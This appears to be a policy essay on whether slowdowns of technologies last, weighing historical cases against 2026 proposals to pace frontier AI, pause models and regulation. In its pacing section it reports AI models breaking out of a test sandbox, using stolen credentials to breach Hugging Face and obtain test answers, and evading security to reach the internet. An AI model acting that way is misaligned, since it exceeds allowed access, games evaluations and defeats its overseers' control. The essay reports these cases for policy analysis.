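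Researchers had deliberately infected people before Covid, so the practice was not taboo in itself. AI Impacts counts at least 60 of these challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, covering 25 pathogens. But researchers usually chose diseases that doctors could cure or that passed without lasting harm. In spring 2020, Covid had no proven treatment and unknown long-term effects. Ethics boards, which must approve experiments on people, had the same reason as other regulators to fear blame more than delay. Opponents also cited past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades.

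Supporters replied that the risk of death for young, healthy adults was comparable to that of donating a kidney, which doctors allow. More than 30,000 people offered to take part. But the trials still might not have been useful, because results from people in their twenties might not apply to those over 70, who were in the most danger, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of vaccinated people.

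All three things that helped nuclear power were weak here. Laboratories had no virus ready to use, and the leading vaccine companies did not need the method enough to fight for it. A legal route existed, but boards had to judge each study separately, and few researchers submitted proposals in 2020. Ethics boards therefore faced less pressure than the value of an earlier vaccine might suggest. When the London team applied, a specially convened committee approved its study in February 2021, ten weeks after Britain had started vaccinating the public.

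## How much can a few dozen cases prove?

The energy crisis after 2022 helped bring reactors back, while the Covid pandemic did little for challenge trials. The difference between two cases can have many explanations, so the table compares twelve slowdowns on ten conditions. Six of the slowdowns ended, and six have held for more than 25 years.

"Security" means that leaders thought the technology vital to national security. "Many able" means that more than a handful of countries or firms could have gone ahead. Moving the work abroad can count as a workaround. A restriction is "hard to repeal" if several bodies must agree to end it.

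| Case | Buyers | Security | Substitute | Workaround | Many able | Hard to repeal | Organised opponents | Evidence of safety | Skills lost | Outside shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ended** | | | | | | | | | | |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–79 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Encryption exports, 1990s | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
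| Embryonic stem cells, US, 2001–09 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Self-driving cars, after the 2018 and 2023 accidents | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Landmines, states near Russia, until 2025–26 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| **Held for more than 25 years** | | | | | | | | | | |
| Civil nuclear explosions, US, from 1973 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
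| Supersonic flight over the US, from 1973 | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| New reactors, US, from the late 1970s | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| GM crops, Europe, from 1998 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |

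### Which conditions fit the outcomes?

Whether a technology had a good substitute best distinguishes the slowdowns that lasted from those that ended. Five of the six that lasted had one, compared with one of the six that ended. The exceptions are human cloning, which nobody has resumed despite the lack of a close substitute, and stem cells, where the federal limits ended even though reprogrammed skin cells offered a substitute.

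All three restrictions in the table that were hard to repeal lasted, but so did three that were not. For example, the FAA could have rewritten its supersonic ban by itself at any time in fifty years. Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, is not in the table, but it lasted only from 1920 to 1933 even though ending it took a constitutional amendment.

The slowdown ended for both technologies that leaders thought vital to security, although South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. The slowdown ended in five of the eight cases where many countries or firms could go ahead.

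Buyers alone don't explain the difference between the groups in this table, since they appear twice in each. Organised opposition explains almost as little, because it was present in eleven of the twelve cases. For example, marchers campaigned against nuclear fallout in the late 1950s, and drivers' unions have lobbied against robotaxis. The exception is encryption, where government agencies defended the export controls themselves. Workarounds, evidence of safety and outside shocks were about equally common in both groups, and only the reactor industry clearly lost its skills.

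Combinations of factors fit the cases better than single factors do. Every lasting slowdown except solar geoengineering had a substitute for the technology, a rule that was hard to repeal, or both. Among the slowdowns that faded, only the one on stem cells had either. Tests of solar geoengineering in the stratosphere remain stalled, although no treaty bans them and nothing else would cool the planet as quickly.

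Slowdowns also ended when buyers or security officials wanted the technology and had no good substitute, as with encryption, self-driving cars, nuclear tests and landmines. Margarine is an exception. Shoppers wanted a spread cheaper than butter, but the federal tax on margarine lasted 64 years. Work on recombinant DNA and stem cells resumed without demand from buyers or security officials, because researchers wanted to continue and one official body could relax the rules. Both conditions also held for gain-of-function research, but halts on it keep returning.

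Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, is a formal method for comparing cases. Researchers score each case on every condition and on the outcome, then list the combinations that occur. They use Boolean algebra to remove conditions that make no difference and find the shortest combinations that go with the outcome.

### Luck and judgement

Political scientists who simulated this kind of analysis found that small scoring errors can change its results. The table has the same weakness, and its twelve cases cover only twelve of the 1,024 possible combinations of its ten yes-or-no conditions.

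Luck could also explain the result for substitutes. Six of the twelve cases had a substitute. If substitutes made no difference, assigning them at random to six of the twelve cases would put at least five in the lasting group about 4 per cent of the time (37 of 924 possible arrangements). But the table tests ten conditions, and with ten independent tries, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck could be as high as a third.

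Several scores could reasonably be different. In 1987 DuPont had candidates to replace CFCs, but none on sale at a price customers would pay. Someone scoring the case as of that year would record that CFCs had buyers and no good substitute. CFCs would then be an exception to the rule that slowdowns end under those conditions.

People also disagree about what counts as success. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites American munitions rules as a precedent because they held back private companies' use of cryptography until 1996. The table lists the same controls as a slowdown that ended. Hatz found similar disagreement about the Baruch Plan. Researchers tend to treat its failure as a warning, but Zaidi and Dafoe stress how unusual it was for great powers to discuss avoiding an arms race at all.

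Whether a restriction looks lasting also depends on when one checks. In 2020 the landmine treaty would have looked like a lasting restriction in Finland and Poland. Jeffrey Heninger writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. That partly reflects when the restrictions began, since a slowdown that started in 1973 cannot have lasted more than 53 years by 2026. His example is that the United States built no new nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but he admits in a note that this is not quite fair. The period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and utilities finished a reactor in 2016 that they had begun in 1973.

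### Which slowdowns do people remember?

Suppose that 90 of 100 slowdowns fade and ten last. If a list includes all ten lasting cases but only five of the faded ones, two-thirds of the slowdowns on it lasted, when the true figure is one in ten. Short pauses are easy to miss. Toyota and Nvidia both stopped road tests of self-driving cars in 2018, and few histories of technology will mention it.

The size of this error depends on how much more likely a lasting case is to get onto the list. If that ratio is r, then:

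odds on the list = r × true odds

In the example, the list includes every lasting case but only one in 18 faded cases, so r is 18. The true odds of 1 to 9 that a slowdown lasts become 2 to 1 on the list.

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that the bias runs the other way. People remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but they mostly forget the technologies that nobody built. Few people have heard of the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas's survey covers only publicly documented cases, so it may undercount restraint. He adds that people may also misread the cases they do remember, by assuming that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

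If Maas is right and lasting slowdowns are only half as likely to be recorded as ones that fade, r is 0.5, and the same list of fifteen would imply that 80 per cent of slowdowns last. Because nobody knows r, a list alone cannot show whether lasting slowdowns are rare or common. The table cannot show this either, because its even split between the two groups was a choice.

Choosing cases by outcome can also make the wrong condition look important. Someone who studied only the six lasting slowdowns would find organised opponents in all of them and might conclude that opponents make slowdowns last, but the other six cases show why that would be a mistake. The comparison is still useful for judging whether substitutes matter, provided nobody picked the cases because they had one. But protest attracts historians, which may be one reason so many well-known slowdowns had organised opponents.

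### Three collections of cases

People interested in whether anyone could slow AI compiled three collections of restrained technologies. They were looking for cases of restraint, so the collections are better evidence that restraint can happen than of how often it does.

The largest set of cases is the list behind Maas's essay. Maas described it as having about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. He subjectively rated each for how strong the restraint was and how far its lessons apply to advanced AI.

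AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition, counting only cases where actors had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then chose promising ones to study. They finished three studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

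AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that its researchers have not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and fracking. Even the finished studies may not meet the project's own definition, because AI Impacts could not say whether the actors were passing up closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, offered a looser list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She named technologies that, she guessed, were valuable and had been drastically slowed by concern about safety or ethics. She wondered whether biological and chemical weapons belonged there or simply weren't useful.

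One of her examples is the American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s until 2006, but there was still no licensed vaccine in 2025, so scientific difficulty probably accounts for much of the delay.

Grace also points out that technologies can move slowly when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She takes this as evidence that economic pressure is weaker than people think. The example is also a reason to be careful with the rest of her list, because a valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade even when nobody has an ethical objection to it.

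Critics of Maas's list make a similar point about early electric cars. They think poor batteries are a far more likely explanation for the decline than the masculine image of petrol cars, since even lithium-ion batteries now store almost four times as much energy per kilogram as they did in the early 1990s. Defenders reply that the two explanations overlap, since people saw electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and did not need cranking by hand. That is plausible, but the battery would still be the underlying problem, and the case is weak evidence on whether a society can choose to hold back a technology that works.

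Another objection is that many entries describe restraint in only one or two countries. Italy's rejection of nuclear power, for example, did not stop France from building reactors.

### What would have happened anyway?

Showing that a restriction caused a slowdown requires knowing what would have happened without it, because technologies often stall for other reasons. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined eleven long records of performance, such as the efficiency of farm tractors, the length of bridges and the brightness of artificial light. It found 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

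By those figures, the technologies spent about 45 per cent of the time on a plateau (378 of 838 years). The percentage is rough, because the researchers picked out the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis. They suggested six possible causes, including regulation, physical limits, changing prices and research money going elsewhere. A twenty-year stall after a new rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused it.

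A later search avoided some of the bias in the collections because it started from data. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked through several hundred graphs for technologies that had paused for an outside reason and then grown unusually fast. He found one example, the land speed record. It barely moved between 1939 and 1963, mainly because the Second World War diverted industry. Jet engines then raised it rapidly for two years, but it did not quite return to its old trend.

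In one search for graphs that showed a ban and then a recovery, the best match was the graph for optical fibres. Progress in optical fibres stopped in the 1980s because the next generation needed three design changes at once, but anyone who looked only at the graph could have mistaken this for the effect of a ban.

Heninger's result suggests that technologies seldom recover the progress they lose in a pause. But many of the graphs had no clear trend, and he did not count how many showed any kind of outside pause, so we cannot calculate a rate from his one example.

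The same difficulty affects claims about campaigns. If protesters raise the chance of a ban from 50 to 60 per cent and the ban passes, historians will probably give them most of the credit, though they added only ten percentage points.

People overestimate the effect of disasters for the same reason. Aeroplanes were already faster than passenger airships when the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and Pan Am began flying passengers across the Atlantic two years later, yet people often say the fire ended passenger airships. Only two airlines had flown Concorde in the quarter of a century before its crash near Paris in 2000. It returned to service in 2001, and high costs and weak demand helped to end it in 2003. American reactor orders had also collapsed before Three Mile Island. An accident may still speed up a technology's decline or make it harder to reverse.

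### Conditions that come together

The table lists both an outside shock and a security interest for the landmine and nuclear test cases, so those cases cannot show which mattered more. Conditions can also cause each other. Organised opponents press for rules that are hard to repeal, and a restriction can create a market for substitutes, as the Montreal Protocol did.

Comparing two parts of the same case helps because much of the background stays the same. Europe's restrictions on planting GM crops lasted while its imports of GM feed continued, under the same institutions and in the same years. But this comparison can't show whether the imports continued because the feed had no substitute or because the farm lobby was strong.

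American policy on CFCs in the 1970s gives a cleaner comparison. Aerosol cans and refrigerators used the same chemicals, and the same scientific warning applied to both, but the federal government banned CFCs only in aerosols, which had cheap alternatives. This is better evidence that substitutes matter than the count of five cases against one, although aerosols were also easier for worried shoppers to give up.

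## Do money, copying and foreign rivals work against an AI slowdown?

Unlike CFC aerosols, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors) has no cheap replacement. Customers can use an older model, but it does less. Even so, in 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI asked for a slower pace.

### The pacing proposals

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet. The models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Pacing means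 deliberately slowing frontier AI progress without halting it.

The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI if that became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

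Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had could take over the entire internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

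1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

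Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the essay within hours, as did Elon Musk (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block its training or release. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and could not pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he feared authoritarian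 states would build powerful AI first.

OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

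Some critics think companies should not set the pace at all. One reason, given by Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, is that people rise to lead AI companies partly because they believe in the benefits, and they expect enormous personal rewards from continuing. Amodei's proposed law would partly meet this objection by letting officials block a model. His company's own measures do not, because Anthropic can withdraw them, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes them as experiments.

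Other critics object to the aim. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also doubts its strategy of staying near the front to set an example, because he thinks this makes other companies race too.

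### What has slowed so far?

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

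OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and in August its largest planned runs of one type of training were still on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

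These slowdowns are relative to what the companies had planned. Nobody has shown that frontier AI is improving more slowly than before, and some evidence suggests it is improving faster. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reported.

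Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make their work 20 per cent faster, they lose less than three days of progress by waiting.

Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference between that and the 14-day wait to investors and competition. Häggström considers the effect over six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The longer waits would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but only if research nearly stopped during each one.

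### Who gains from going ahead?

AI companies can charge for access to their models, so they keep more of the value they create than a solar geoengineering company could. Restrictions on AI are also easy to avoid at present, because most measures that slow frontier training are voluntary.

Many people outside the AI companies also have money at stake. About 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Barnett points out that investors are funding data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A slowdown would therefore cost shareholders money quickly, while the benefit of any accident it prevented would be shared by everyone.

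An AI company loses more by waiting when it has close competitors. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks. Competition also limits how much value each company can keep, since customers can switch to a similar model. Each company may therefore gain less from AI overall but lose more by falling behind.

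The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 suggests that financial pressure does not always favour speed. Anthropic's shares had a record-breaking debut in November, then fell below their initial price of $83 later that month. On the morning Amodei announced the delay, they rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85. Investors did not respond to the delay by driving the price down, though one morning's trading cannot show that they like a slower pace.

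A longer fall would make it harder for companies to raise money for chips and data centres, which would slow them down, but it might also lead executives to release models sooner to reassure investors. A shortage of money could slow AI more than any of the pacing proposals.

### Copying and computer chips

Even if a company holds back a model, others can gain similar abilities. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with American ones, according to Axios. Developers can also use distillation, training a model on a better one's answers.

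AI companies disagree about how much to restrict the copying and sharing of powerful models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July that making powerful AI widely available protects people from control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei wanted tighter controls on distillation and on the chips that help China build strong open-weight models. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but denies ever wanting to ban open-weight models. OpenAI hid the written reasoning of an earlier model, o1-preview, partly to prevent distillation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

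Copying weakens a slowdown most when only some companies slow down, or when someone publishes a model that others can build on. But copying does not always weaken a slowdown. If the leading companies stop improving their models, those who copy them have nothing newer to learn from.

Training is much easier to control than use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

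Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, 100 chips could train an equally capable one in the same length of time after about six years at the slowest rate, or less than two years at the fastest. A rule that limits only large training runs would therefore have to cover smaller ones every year to keep restricting the same level of ability.

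The supply of chips, by contrast, makes a slowdown easier to sustain. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Governments can therefore monitor these scarce chips, much as they monitor enriched uranium.

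This advantage could shrink. Smugglers already move chips without leaving formal records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is rising quickly. Researchers are also learning to train one model across many separate sites, each of which might be small enough to escape notice.

### The United States and China

Fear of China is the usual reason for thinking that American companies cannot slow down. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei thinks this lead is enough for reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can also slow China. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, agrees with him on this.

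The two governments have started to talk about AI. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. A hotline helps governments respond to accidents and could build some trust, but it does not limit which AI models either country trains.

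### How long could a joint pause last?

An agreement to pause would have to hold while each side's supply of chips kept growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to work out how long that could last. He wanted to test a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes these main assumptions:

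- One country leads and the other is six months behind.
- The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which accounts for 81 per cent of its progress at first.
- Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Four times as much of it makes research twice as fast.
- Both countries pay for inspections, and either can restart its programme if it catches the other cheating.

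A leader that is six months ahead could stop alone for up to a year before its rival overtook it. The rival would slow down as the gap closed, because it would have less to learn from the leader.

In a joint pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same, but the follower's stock of chips keeps growing, so the later it started cheating, the faster it could close the gap. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

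Gan then works out whether inspections are worthwhile. He gives each country 2.5 points for a pause that both keep, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for a race. By the same formula as in the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time to deter cheating, which is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1).

If inspectors would detect cheating m times a month on average, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a smaller w requires more intense inspections. Each country gains 1.5 points from a pause compared with a race, and inspections reduce its payoff by 27m points, so it will accept them only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation therefore requires w to be at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or about 6.9 months. In the main example, w falls below that in month 19.

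| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8, almost the whole of a 36-month pause |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
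| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of each change is more useful than the exact month. The model also sets a low standard for inspections. At a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A government that feared losing everything would want a much higher chance of detection.

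A rival that overtakes a paused leader may gain only a temporary lead. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final stage first because it does research faster once it restarts. How soon a rival could overtake therefore matters only if a country can do something decisive while it is ahead.

Gan also modelled rules that only the leader follows. One, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, makes researchers work with a model that is some months old. The rule cut the leader's own risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent. But when a rival was racing, it raised the risk for the world from 80 to 87 per cent, because it delayed the leader most at the late, dangerous stage and let the rival catch up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter, so any such effect would be smaller.

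Joint pauses do better in the model. A 24-month pause with continued safety research cuts the global risk from 80 to 7 per cent, assuming that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 per cent after the pause and 99 per cent in a race. All these percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of how dangerous a race would be, which nobody has measured.

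### Losing the ability to stop

In Gan's model, the clock would stop if computing power stopped growing. Barnett describes an arrangement that could come closer to this. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. Under the arrangement, governments would ban training runs above a set size, put large groups of chips in monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper. People could still use existing models.

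Barnett assumes that restraint has to be worldwide and that governments cannot rely on containing a dangerous model once it exists. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places that nobody tracks. The other five are almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. A government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted such a model, because the files are easy to copy.

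The paper contains no dates or probabilities. Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance when governments will pass a point of no return, so he recommends acting early. That reasoning could justify early action against almost any technology that might become dangerous, so it is most persuasive for measures with few drawbacks. Tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated might be such measures. He also wants governments to discourage chip sales to small buyers, who would lose some independence by renting computing power instead.

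### Would a long pause destroy skills?

Unlike American reactor builders, AI companies would probably keep many of their skills during a pause on training new models, since they could still sell and maintain existing models and do safety research. Existing models can also do some of the skilled work. Axios reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

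Suppose AI researchers forgot as quickly as some manufacturers. If they lost 10 per cent of their experience each year, they would have 59 per cent left after a five-year pause, or about 8 per cent at the rate estimated for Lockheed's airliner factory. Over the same five years, computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold, which would make research 32 times as fast under Gan's assumptions. If the loss of experience slowed research in proportion, researchers would restart nearly three times as fast as when they stopped, even at Lockheed's rate.

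The growth in chips is the weaker part of that calculation, because companies might buy far fewer if they could not train larger models. Heninger expects progress in algorithms to slow during a pause too. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a pause would limit, and companies pay for those experiments because they expect to sell better models.

Barnett is less confident that this would happen without further rules, and thinks governments would need to restrict research as well as training to hold AI back for more than a few months. The estimates of how quickly training gets cheaper come from years when companies could experiment at any scale they were able to afford, so they cannot show how much of that progress would continue during a pause.

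## Could rules, opponents and governments make an AI slowdown last?

The delays AI companies have announced are voluntary, so a company can end one whenever it changes its mind. Barnett thinks a lasting slowdown would need limits on both training and research, and no law in Europe or the United States limits either. Existing laws mostly make companies assess their models' risks, publish their precautions and report accidents.

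### The laws in force

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue and require them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training one.

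The EU also loosened the AI Act before all of it applied. It postponed duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Companies had the most to gain from lobbying at this stage, because they had not yet paid to comply.

Three American states have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, update it every year and report on each new model's risks before releasing it. They must also tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to the think tank Brookings. New York's RAISE Act adds an oversight office. Illinois, whose governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, is the only state to require an independent audit. Dunne (2026) thinks lawmakers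 intended the three laws to work together.

The penalties are small. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, and New York at most $3 million for repeat offences, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in $1 million in less than two hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless describes compulsory transparency as the right way to start, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

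New York's law is the most likely of the three to change. Its regulators can write detailed rules themselves, whereas California's officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York could therefore quickly tighten its rules after an accident or relax them once people stopped worrying.

### What Washington might add

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. However, Open Magazine's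 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

Congress has struggled to agree on an AI law. A draft released in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

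The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules and license independent verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier to judge whether, with their precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe.

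If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, so officials could stop a model for 135 days before they needed a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it, and lift it once the danger had passed.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, so their sponsors would have to start again.

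| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Could officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force | Yes, from the European market |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Yes, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Under negotiation in September | Yes |
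| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Yes, by order of the Homeland Security Department |

The Senate draft would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

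### Would these rules ratchet?

European rules on GM crops lasted partly because farmers could not plant a crop until officials approved it. Under every American measure in the table, a company can go ahead unless someone stops it. Even an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire if the Commerce Department did nothing.

Officials who do not have to approve a model also have less reason to be cautious, since nobody can blame them for approving a harmful one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in another proposal, which would require a federal test before release but let the company release the model anyway if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would hold companies back only if the agency had enough staff to finish the tests on time.

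The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary loosen the law by raising the thresholds that bring a developer under it, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower them as training gets cheaper.

The bill would also create a group with a reason to defend it, since licensed verifiers would earn their living from its requirements. But the companies they judged would pay them, which might make them lenient. The bill would require an annual report to Congress on whether the verifiers remain independent.

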